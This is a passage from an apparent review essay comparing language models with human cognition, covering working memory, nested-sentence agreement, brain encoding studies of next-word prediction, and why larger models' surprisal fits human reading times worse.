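Wang and colleagues tested nine models, all of which were nearly perfect at 1-, 2- and 3-back. One of them was Llama 3 8B, and Hu and Lewis had found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B retrieved the right letter only 14% of the time at 2-back. The way researchers present the task must matter a lot, and a poor score in one format doesn't show that a model has a fixed capacity.

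Video is much harder for models. In *M3Eval*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people and models two similar videos in a row and asked about one of them.

| | Correct when the video in question came second (%) | Correct when it came first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.1 | 38.2 |

In people, a later video disrupted memory of an earlier one far more than the reverse. Most models showed only a small difference, and in four of the nine systems tested it ran in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues suggest the difference is small because attention reaches early and late material equally well. The percentages are consistent with 55 questions in each column, so Gemini's gap amounts to about five questions. The direction of the gap in any single model is therefore uncertain, while the gap in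 people is clearer.

Huang and colleagues also ran an n-back task with video clips, in which the last clip had to match the scene or action of the clip n places earlier. They varied n and the total number of clips separately. If n is 2 and there are nine clips, for example, the first six are irrelevant. People got worse as n grew but only slightly worse with more clips, which suggests that they dropped the old ones. Models stayed level or even improved as n grew, and got much worse with more clips. Their performance may have stayed level partly because many models were hardly better than chance and had little room to fall. This doesn't explain the decline with more clips, which fits Gong's finding that irrelevant items disturb the decision.

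### Three extra words

Interference may also explain a well-known failure with nested sentences, where one subject and verb sit inside another pair, as in "The keys that the man holds are red". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences like this. The models were nearly perfect on the inner verb.

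Then the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". All four models now did worse than chance on the inner verb when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural, preferring "hold" to "holds" more than half the time. They still did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", although it is further from its subject, so distance is not the main difficulty. In terms of cue-based retrieval, "man" has two plural competitors, but the study didn't examine the models' attention to test this explanation.

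In an earlier experiment, people had also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they had stayed above chance. That experiment was in Italian, while the GPT-2 test was in English. Andrew Lampinen raised the more serious objection that the people had received instructions and practice and the models had received neither. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), Lampinen found that even after this training, people were near chance on the first difficult sentences they saw. When Lampinen gave larger models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

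A fair test has to make sure that both the people and the models know the task. In the n-back studies, neglecting this made some models appear to have a humanlike memory limit. With nested sentences, it made the models appear to lack an ability that people have. GPT-2 did fail on these sentences without help, but the comparison doesn't show that transformers in general can't process nesting.

### Giving a model a worse memory

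If perfect storage makes transformers unlike people, a model with a worse memory might be more humanlike, and it might also learn better. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network on an artificial language with nested sentences. The network failed when it had to deal with the full language from the start. It succeeded when Elman gave it simple sentences first, or when he wiped its memory every few words and gradually lengthened the interval. Elman called this "starting small" and suggested that children's limited memory might help them in the same way. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later got networks to learn similar languages without starting small, and in their simulations starting small could make learning worse.

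Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested a related idea on transformers. Their models' memory faded throughout training instead of growing. They multiplied the attention weight of a token $d$ places back by

$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d-E+1}{n-E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

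where $n$ is the length of the context window, $\alpha$ sets the rate of forgetting, $e$ is about 2.718, and $E$ is the length of a buffer in which nothing fades. In their main version, $E$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 2. With a window of 256 tokens, a token 9 places back would keep its full weight, one 10 places back would keep 64%, and one 100 places back 17%.

Without the buffer, models with fading memory were worse at predicting words and made spelling mistakes. With the buffer, they did better than models with perfect memory. Their scores on a grammar test were 1.0 percentage point higher after training on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and 2.3 points higher after training on 100 million. The improvement in word prediction was small, about the same as the difference between training runs with different random starting weights, but it was consistent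 when the researchers compared runs with the same starting weights. The researchers expect the benefit to disappear when models train on as much text as commercial models do, because a model can then learn from the text that nearby words usually matter most.

The same models became worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, whether reading time was measured by key presses or by gaze, and with both amounts of training text. So a model with a more humanlike memory can learn language better and still predict human reading times less well.

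Other studies found the opposite effect on reading times. Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli improved GPT-2's predictions of reading times by adding a slight preference for recent words after training, but they had tuned this preference to those same reading times. Christian Clark and colleagues also improved predictions by training models whose attention heads penalized distant words by different amounts. So the result depends on the kind of forgetting, and on whether it is present during training or only added afterwards.

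Timkey and Linzen limited the number of retrievals instead. They built a recurrent network with a single attention head, so that it makes one retrieval per word, and tested it on phrases from an experiment with people. People accept "cuts" more readily after "the drawer with the knife" than after "the drawer with the handle", although the drawer is the subject in both. They also accept a plural verb more readily after "the drawer with the handles" than after "the drawer with the handle". The network's attention shifted towards the distracting noun in both cases, and the two effects added up, as they do in people. But when there was no matching distractor, people correctly rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, while the network gave the true subject only 53% to 56% of the attention that the two nouns received.

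GPT-2's surprisal also showed the human pattern, so limiting a model to a single head wasn't necessary to produce humanlike errors. The main advantage of a single head is that there is only one retrieval to measure, whereas in GPT-2 one head was sensitive to the distractor's number but not its meaning, and another showed the opposite pattern.

Wang and colleagues tried a limit inspired by Cowan's four chunks. A model first wrote up to four notes about what it had seen, then answered from the notes alone. This brought its digit spans much closer to those of people. Telling models to imitate a person with a limited memory generally didn't. But even the models with notes made different mistakes from people. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models with four notes, the figure was 94%, because they often left off the end of the list. For models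 that were only told to imitate human memory, it was 56%, because they tended to repeat the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle.

Which words a limited memory keeps may matter as much as how many. In Thamma and Heilbron's models, forgetting depends only on distance, but people remember some distant words and lose some recent ones. In 2022, Michael Hahn and colleagues built a model with limited memory that learned which words were most worth keeping. It predicted human reading times better than a model with perfect memory, especially for nested sentences.

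## Do brains predict the next word as language models do?

Language models learn by predicting the next token. According to predictive coding theory, the brain also constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself. If that holds for language, a brain and a transformer could share an objective despite their different structures.

The claim that the brain predicts the next word can mean that people anticipate words before they hear them, that the brain's language system learns by predicting words, or that brains and models represent language in the same way. Each could be true without the others. Someone could learn a language without predicting words and still expect "Christmas" after "Merry", and two systems with different learning objectives could both learn to represent which words are nouns.

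### The N400

In 1980, Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they read sentences one word at a time. Most sentences ended sensibly, but some ended oddly, as in "He spread the warm bread with socks". About 400 milliseconds after "socks", the voltage was more negative than after an ordinary ending. Researchers call this response the N400. Less expected words produce a larger N400 even when they make sense. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, surprisal reliably predicts the size of the N400, even when it is calculated with simple models that use only the last few words.

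The N400 comes after the word, so it doesn't prove that the reader had predicted anything. "Socks" is also harder to fit into the meaning of the sentence, whether or not the reader expected "butter". In 2005, Katherine DeLong, Thomas Urbach and Kutas tried to separate the two explanations with sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly…". Most people expect "a kite", but some versions continued with "an airplane". "An" means the same as "a", but it can't come directly before "kite". The N400 was larger at "an", which suggests that readers already had the word "kite" in mind, including its first sound. In 2018, Mante Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They found the expected effect on the nouns but no reliable effect on the articles, so if readers predict the form of a word this precisely, the effect is very small.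 *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* accepts that prediction affects the N400, but considers it likely that people combine prediction with fitting each word into the sentence after it arrives.

People are good at predicting words when asked to. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), 50 people went through a podcast transcript and guessed each of its 5,113 words from the ones before. On average, 28% of them guessed a given word correctly, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The share of people who guessed a word correctly correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 assigned to that word, and for about half the words, GPT-2's top guess was also the most common guess among people. But people may not make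 such guesses when simply listening.

### Predicting a brain signal from a model's vectors

To study ordinary listening and reading, researchers use encoding models. An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's internal activity. People read or hear a text while a machine records their brains, and researchers run the same text through the language model. For each word or sentence, they then have a vector $x$ from the model and a measurement $y$ from each place in the brain. The regression finds the weights $w$ that bring this prediction closest to the measurements:

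$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

Researchers typically fit the weights on about 80% of the text and use them to predict brain activity for the rest. The model's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity on this unseen text. They test on unseen text because GPT-2 XL's vectors, for example, have 1,600 entries, and a regression with that many weights can fit pure noise in data from a few hundred sentences.

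Even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1, because brain recordings contain a lot of noise. Researchers therefore divide a model's correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, estimated the ceiling by predicting one person's recordings from those of other people. If the ceiling is 0.32 and a model's correlation is 0.24, the model scores 75%. A score of 100% means the model predicts a person's recordings about as well as other people's recordings do. With a ceiling of 0.32, though, such a model explains only about 10% of the variation in the recordings, since 0.32² ≈ 0.10.

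### GPT-2's near-perfect score

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. Two sets came from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag brain activity by several seconds. GPT-2 XL performed best overall.

| Recording | People | Text | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
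| Electrodes on the brain | 5 | 52 separate sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI | 5 | Stories of about 5 minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. They also found that an untrained GPT-2 XL, with random weights, reached about 51% on average, and suggested that the transformer's structure contributes to the match.

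In 2025, Nima Hadidi, Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues challenged these results. Schrimpf's team had divided the material into training and test parts at random, so the third sentence of a passage about beekeeping might be in the test part while the second and fourth were in the training part. Because the brain signal changes slowly and the topic stays the same, a regression can do well on the third sentence just by copying the responses to its neighbours. Hadidi's team built a model that used only information about which measurements were close together in time, with no information about language. It reproduced two of the main results: the link between brain scores and next-word prediction, and the advantage of models like GPT-2 over models like BERT, which learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides. Both results practically disappeared when the team kept neighbouring sentences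 in the same part.

The untrained model's high score also has a simple explanation. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that on the short passages, untrained GPT-2 XL explained nothing about brain activity that the length of each sentence and its position in the passage didn't already explain. A network with random weights can pass on both kinds of information, so its score is not good evidence that transformers resemble brains.

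Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who worked on the podcast study, agrees with the criticism of random splits but warns against applying it to the whole field. In *Open reviews* (2025), he lists many studies that kept neighbouring material together or tested on a new story, though he admits his list is biased towards work he knows. He also points out that the link between brain scores and next-word prediction has appeared in larger datasets, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people. Schrimpf's recordings were few and unusual, so not finding the link in them doesn't show that it is absent in general.

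### Prediction or German translation?

Even where the link holds, it may not mean that the brain's goal is to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, used fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcasts. They compared 97 sets of vectors from language software, including language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech. They measured how well each set predicted brain activity and how useful it was for other purposes.

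| What the vectors can predict | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other 96 sets of vectors | 0.86 |
| The vectors of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

The reasoning that links brain scores to prediction would also imply, from the last row, that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, though none of the five people spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that some vectors contain more useful information about language, such as word classes, topics and what a pronoun refers to. The same information is necessary for a model to predict words, a translation system to translate and the brain to understand language.

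They also compared the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth layer predicted brain activity best, and adding the last layer to it didn't improve the fit anywhere in the cortex. This is evidence against one form of anticipation, in which some part of the brain represents the next word the way GPT-2's output does, because the last layer should then have improved the fit in that part. It is weaker evidence about how the brain learns, because the ninth layer's weights also came from training on next-word prediction.

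A defender of predictive coding could reply that the brain predicts meanings rather than particular words, or that fMRI is too coarse to detect the predictions. Antonello and Huth accept that both are possible. They argue that encoding models don't currently support the theory, but they don't claim to have refuted it. They also ask its defenders to say what result would count against it.

### Signals before the word begins

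Brain activity that matches a word before the word begins seems to be more direct evidence of prediction. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for it in electrode recordings of nine people listening to the podcast. They gave each word a single vector, the same wherever the word occurred, and fitted a separate regression for each moment before and after the start of a word. The fit was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was better than chance from about 800 milliseconds before.

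Goldstein and colleagues then compared words that GPT-2 predicted correctly with words it got wrong. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity before the word matched the wrong prediction, and activity afterwards matched the word people actually heard. They concluded that brains and language models both continuously predict the next word, though by different internal mechanisms.

The early signal could appear without prediction because neighbouring words are related. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock". Half a second before "Holmes" begins, the listener's brain is responding to "Sherlock". A regression can link the vector for "Holmes" to this earlier response, even if the brain has predicted nothing. To address this, Goldstein and colleagues removed pairs of words that occurred more than once and, in another test, removed the information that each vector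 shared with the one before. The early signal remained in both tests.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether these precautions are enough. They analyzed magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. They found the same early signal, and it was stronger for predictable words. Then they repeated the analysis with the sound of the audiobook in place of the brain recordings. A sound recording can't predict upcoming words, but the vector for a word still predicted the sound that came before it, and did so better for predictable words. Both patterns remained after they applied the two precautions, and also appeared in the sound of Goldstein's podcast.

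Removing shared information from the vectors doesn't help, because the vectors still identify the words. The relation between "Sherlock" and "Holmes" remains in the sound and in the brain's response to it, so the regression can learn that relation again. The same objection probably applies to the test with wrong guesses. GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words, so the guess also carries information about what the listener has just heard.

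A second set of recordings, from 27 people, supports this explanation. These people heard computer-generated speech with varying speed and pauses. The advantage for predictable words was missing from the sound of this speech, and the researchers didn't find it reliably in the brain recordings either.

Schönmann's team argues that this method can't show that people predict words, but doesn't deny that they do. In a public review of an earlier version of the paper, a referee objected that the team had shown why simple corrections fail but hadn't settled whether relations between words explain the whole early signal.

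Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, ran a different test on data from the same three Sherlock Holmes listeners and the podcast recordings. They fitted a regression to activity 300 milliseconds after a word began, when the response is strongest, and applied the same weights to earlier moments. If the brain activates its representation of a word in advance, these weights should also work before the word begins. They worked for at most the last 400 milliseconds before it, so most of the early signal isn't an early version of the response to the word. The brain could still predict a word with a different pattern of activity from the one it uses when the word arrives. This is hard to rule out because the pattern also keeps changing after the word begins.

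The two groups disagree about where the early signal comes from. Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of the eight preceding words from each vector and still found the signal, so they conclude that relations between neighbouring words don't explain it. But the test with the audiobook's sound shows that such relations can survive this kind of correction, at least when it removes the influence of only one preceding word.

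### Eight words ahead

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) argue in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* that the brain predicts much further ahead than the next word. They analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people, who listened to stories for about 26 minutes each on average. They first predicted brain activity from GPT-2's vector for the current word, then added its vectors for seven later words. The fit improved most, by 23% on average, when the last of these words was eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Areas at the front of the brain tended to match more distant words than areas in the temporal lobe, near the ears. They also retrained GPT-2 to predict both the next word and a more abstract representation of the word eight places ahead. This improved the fit in frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2%.

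The benefit of later words might not come from prediction, though. GPT-2's vector for a word also contains information about the words before it, so the later vectors could give a fuller description of what the person is hearing now. Caucheteux and colleagues got a similar but smaller improvement when they replaced the real later words with a continuation written by GPT-2. But that continuation also depends on the preceding text, so the result doesn't settle whether the benefit comes from prediction.

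Azizpour's team looked for the same effect in the faster MEG and electrode recordings. Adding the next word improved the fit only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, roughly when the next word starts. Adding the previous word improved the fit from the start of the current word, so the brain seems to keep past words active but not to activate future ones. The researchers suggest that fMRI, which blends several words into each measurement, may pick up expectations about the general meaning of what comes next. If so, people may anticipate the direction of a story without predicting its exact words.

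### English models and Chinese listeners

The evidence that brains and models represent language in similar ways is stronger, at least for some kinds of information. In the podcast study, GPT-2's vectors, which change with context, predicted brain activity better than vectors that stay the same for each word. Averaging all of GPT-2's vectors for a word into one removed this advantage, and swapping vectors between occurrences of the same word made the fit much worse. The brain's response to a word therefore depends on the word's context, in a way that GPT-2 partly captures.

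GPT-2 is an old model, trained on English and tested mostly on English speakers. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared seven models with fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Two of the models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same design and size but were trained on different mixtures of languages. The table gives scores as a percentage of the noise ceiling.

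| Model | Training text | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | About 90% English | 85 | 50 | 70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | About 55% Chinese | 59 | 85 | 54 |
| XLM-R | Many languages | 83 | 82 | 81 |

Each of the first two models matched the listeners of its main training language best. The transformer design therefore doesn't explain the match by itself, and English has no special status. The study covers only three languages, and a different institution recorded each one, so differences between scanners may have affected the numbers. Those differences are unlikely to explain the two models' opposite patterns, because both models were compared with the same recordings.

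The result fits the idea that models match brains when they have learned the regularities of a language the listener knows. But it also fits the idea that brains and models both predict the next word, since a model trained mostly on English predicts Chinese poorly. Guo and colleagues found that models generally matched brains better in languages in which they predicted words better, but Antonello and Huth warn about this kind of correlation. XLM-R is more informative because it learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so it shows that a model can match the brain well without training to predict the next word.

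*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested the same three languages and also found that transformers predicted brain activity in each. The layers that best fitted brain activity were not the ones expected from surprisal. The study suggests that brain scores may mainly reflect the meanings of individual words, which brains and models could both represent without processing sentences in the same way.

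### Telling a shared goal from shared statistics

To show that people anticipate a word, researchers would have to find more information about it in the brain than the preceding speech contains. Schönmann and colleagues suggest using the predictability of the speech as a benchmark. The brain signal didn't exceed this benchmark in their MEG data, but less noisy recordings from electrodes might. They also suggest choosing passages in which earlier sounds and words reveal little about what comes next, so that a regression can't learn such relations.

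Even a clear signal of this kind wouldn't show that the brain learns by predicting, because people could learn words and grammar in some other way and then use that knowledge to predict. A better test would be to train several copies of one model on the same text with different goals, such as predicting the next word, filling in gaps or translating, and compare how well they match the brain. If they all matched equally well, the statistics of language would be enough to explain the match. If next-word prediction did best even among models whose vectors were equally useful for other language tasks, that would support the idea that the brain shares this goal. Schrimpf's team considered a similar comparison in 2021 but found it too expensive. They also pointed out that engineers have selected model designs for their success at predicting text, so the designs may already favour prediction.

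If prediction is the brain's training goal, an unexpected word should change the connections between neurons so that the word is less unexpected next time. Observing this change would be the most direct evidence that the brain learns by predicting. Antonello and Huth say that a circuit that encodes prediction as a goal of language learning would be strong evidence. fMRI, MEG and electrodes on the brain's surface can't find such a circuit on their own, because they record the combined activity of many neurons rather than changes in individual synapses.

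## Why do better word predictors match human reading less well?

As language models grow and train on more text, they get better at predicting it. Beyond a certain point, though, their surprisal usually gets worse at predicting how long people spend on each word. This is a puzzle for surprisal theory, which explains reading times by how predictable each word is.

### Surprisal theory

John Hale proposed in 2001 that readers find a word harder the less probable it is after the words before it, and Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008. According to the theory, the extra time is proportional to the word's surprisal:

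$$\text{extra time}(w_t) \propto -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Halving a word's probability therefore adds the same amount of reading time whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds, a word with a probability of 1/8 takes 6 milliseconds longer to read than a certain one, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 20 milliseconds longer.

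Hale justified the logarithm by considering the grammatical structures that a sentence could still have. Suppose the structures compatible with the words so far have a total probability of 0.008, and those still compatible after the next word total 0.001. The next word then has a probability of 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, so its surprisal measures how much it ruled out. Levy showed that surprisal also equals how much the word changes a reader's beliefs about the structure. In both versions, the predicted reading difficulty depends only on the word's probability, not on how the reader arrived at that probability. The theory therefore belongs to Marr's first level, which concerns what a system computes.

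Researchers can't observe a reader's probabilities directly. They can ask people to guess the next word, but 100 guesses can't distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001, and according to the theory that difference matters as much as the one between 0.1 and 0.01. So researchers usually take the probabilities from language models.

### Separating surprisal from length and frequency

People spend longer on long and rare words in any context, and such words also tend to be less predictable. A test of the theory therefore has to include length and frequency. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, use a regression of this form:

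$$\text{time}(w_t) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{length}(w_t) + b_2\,\text{frequency}(w_t) + b_3\,\text{surprisal}(w_t) + \dots$$

The dots stand for the same three terms for each of the two previous words, which are included because a difficult word often slows people down on the words after it. Researchers fit the regression with and without the current word's surprisal, then measure how much more probable the full version makes the observed reading times. A language model fits reading times well if including its surprisal makes them much more probable.

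*The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites two large studies that confirm the theory. One covered eleven languages. The other used more than 2.2 million data points from six English datasets and found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Two earlier studies found no reliable effect in Mandarin Chinese, but *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found one in all three of its datasets, using models trained on Chinese text.

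### Larger models, worse fit

Early studies found that better language models fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite for large transformers. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights, against two sets of human data. In one, 181 people pressed a key for each new word of a story. The other recorded the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family and both datasets, each larger model fitted worse than the next smaller one.

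Their regression left out word frequency, but an earlier test of four GPT-2 models included it and produced the same order. But better prediction doesn't always go with a worse fit. The small OPT models generally predicted text better than GPT-2 models of the same size and also fitted reading times better.

Brain imaging shows a similar pattern. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested the same 17 models on recordings of 78 people listening to stories and of two smaller groups reading short passages. Larger models fit worse in both datasets. When they averaged the recordings across people, the trend remained reliable for the stories but not for the passages. Studies that predict brain activity from a model's whole vectors have often found that larger models do better. Both results can be true because a vector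 can contain useful information about a word that the word's surprisal leaves out.

The reversal doesn't appear everywhere. Zhu and colleagues trained five sizes of one model on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese. The table shows how much surprisal from late in training improved the prediction of total reading time. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Text people read | 14 million weights | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
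|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models matched human reading better on the novel, but on the other two texts the match got worse at the largest sizes. The novel is the only story among the three, so its genre might explain the difference, but so might any other feature of that dataset.

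### Too much knowledge of rare words

Large models may fit worse because their predictions draw on facts that readers don't know. If a text says that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, a large model might give the last word a probability of 0.9, or 0.15 bits of surprisal. For a reader who doesn't know the city, the probability might be 1 in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. The model then predicts almost no delay where the reader slows down. Oh and Schuler found errors of this kind in their 17 models. The larger the model, the more it underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives. The models also underestimated the time people spend on names.

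Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best…*, then separated the effect of model size from the effect of training. They used eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, that had learned from the same text in the same order and had been saved at points throughout training. Most of the models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference to the fit. After 300 billion tokens, each model fitted worse than the next smaller one.

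Large models therefore fit human reading poorly because their size lets them keep learning from text after smaller models have reached their limit. Oh and Schuler also trained models smaller than Pythia's smallest. Among the smallest of these, better predictors still fitted human reading better, which helps explain why earlier studies, which used weaker models, found the same pattern.

According to Lin and Schuler, a 2024 follow-up study found that word frequency explains the reversal, because larger models with more training predict rare words better. Zhu and colleagues cite another study in which the reversal persisted after researchers removed the test passages from the training text, so the models hadn't simply memorised those passages.

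### One or two words of context

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading time depends mainly on short word sequences. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting how often it follows the previous n − 1 words in a large collection of text. With n = 2, it considers only the previous word.

Their reason is that the eyes move too quickly for readers to use everything they have read. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the next movement. At that pace, a reader starts preparing to leave a word at most about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous one. The N400 response to the previous word is still under way then, so the reader may not yet have fitted that word into the sentence.

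In one eye-tracking dataset, reading times generally correlated best with surprisal based on single-word frequencies or word pairs, and progressively less with surprisal based on longer n-grams (sequences of n words). Three families of models, tracked through training, matched reading times best when their predictions were most like those of n-grams. Across the three families and two datasets, the correlation between how closely a model's predictions matched those based on word pairs and how well they matched the time people first spent on a word was 0.97 to 0.99. This doesn't establish a cause, because models move away from word-pair statistics during the same stage of training in which they learn about rare words.

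*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) tested the role of context more directly with readers of Chilean Spanish. After controlling for word length and frequency, the standardised effect of surprisal was 0.073 when the model could use the previous 20 words and 0.050 when it could use only three. This suggests that words further back also matter. But the study measured the total time people spent looking at a word, including rereading, while Michaelov and Levy's argument is mainly about the first look.

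The Chinese results also limit the n-gram explanation. The predictions of Zhu and colleagues' largest model moved equally far from three-word statistics on the novel and on the news reports. Yet the model's fit to reading times fell from its peak by 24% to 41% on the news reports, depending on the reading-time measure, and by at most 3% on the novel.

### Predictions from earlier layers

All these studies take surprisal from the last layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens to calculate it at every layer of 21 models, from families including GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. The table shows how much surprisal from different parts of the models improved the prediction, in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words continues the sentence.

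| Human data | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at a word (editorials) | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Key presses (ten stories) | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze choices (the same ten stories) | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

Earlier layers fitted fast reading better. When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze times for the ten stories, which larger models still fitted worse. In a separate test on 13 languages, the last layer was rarely the best, but larger models still did worse in several of them.

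A larger model has more layers, so there is a greater chance that one of them fits well by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the researchers found that in large models, typically around 80% of the inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same model family. However, they chose each best layer using the same data they used to measure its fit, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it is.

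The explanation based on early layers partly overlaps with the others. Surprisal from these layers is closer to surprisal calculated from word pairs, and it improved predictions of human reading most for long and infrequent words. A large model therefore still contains the less informed predictions that fit fast reading, but its later layers refine them with context and knowledge.

Models refine their predictions across layers in different ways. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa with people's guesses about how sentences end. GPT-2 and Pythia reached very similar final predictions (a correlation of 0.92), but Pythia's developed gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the last layer. In all three models, the last layer matched people's guesses best. Guessing gives people time to think, so this fits the Maze result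 and suggests that slower tasks draw on more refined predictions.

Riccio and Maturo tested whether the layers at which a prediction develops also matter for individual words. They calculate a word's surprisal $s_i$ after each of $L$ layers and define its resolution depth as

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{L}$$

This is the average depth at which the surprisal changes. The two invented words below end with the same surprisal in a four-layer model.

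| | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Late word | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.69 |

Across ten models and eight English datasets taken together, people spent longer on late words, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising early ones. The effect was small. Adding $D$ improved the prediction of reading times only about 2% as much as adding surprisal did, and the average improvement per dataset wasn't reliably above zero. The slowdown may mean that people also need more time for predictions that a model completes late, but it doesn't explain why larger models fit reading times worse.

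### Garden-path sentences

Models make a much larger error on sentences that lead readers to a wrong interpretation, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". Most readers think the girl gave food to the lamb, until "remained" rules this out. The sentence means that someone fed the lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, and researchers measure the difference in reading time between the two versions.

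*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes a study by Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues with 2,000 participants. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the two words after it in the ambiguous version of such sentences, but GPT-2's surprisal rose by only about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each bit added roughly 2 milliseconds to reading time, so GPT-2 predicted a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. A 300-millisecond delay would require 150 bits, so the three words would have to be about $10^{45}$ times less likely in the ambiguous version.

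Knowledge of rare words can't explain this gap, because people read the same three words in both versions. Perhaps models underestimate the delay because they keep several interpretations open and people keep fewer. A model's probability for the next word is then an average over the possible structures $s$:

$$P(w) = \sum_s P(w \mid s)\,P(s)$$

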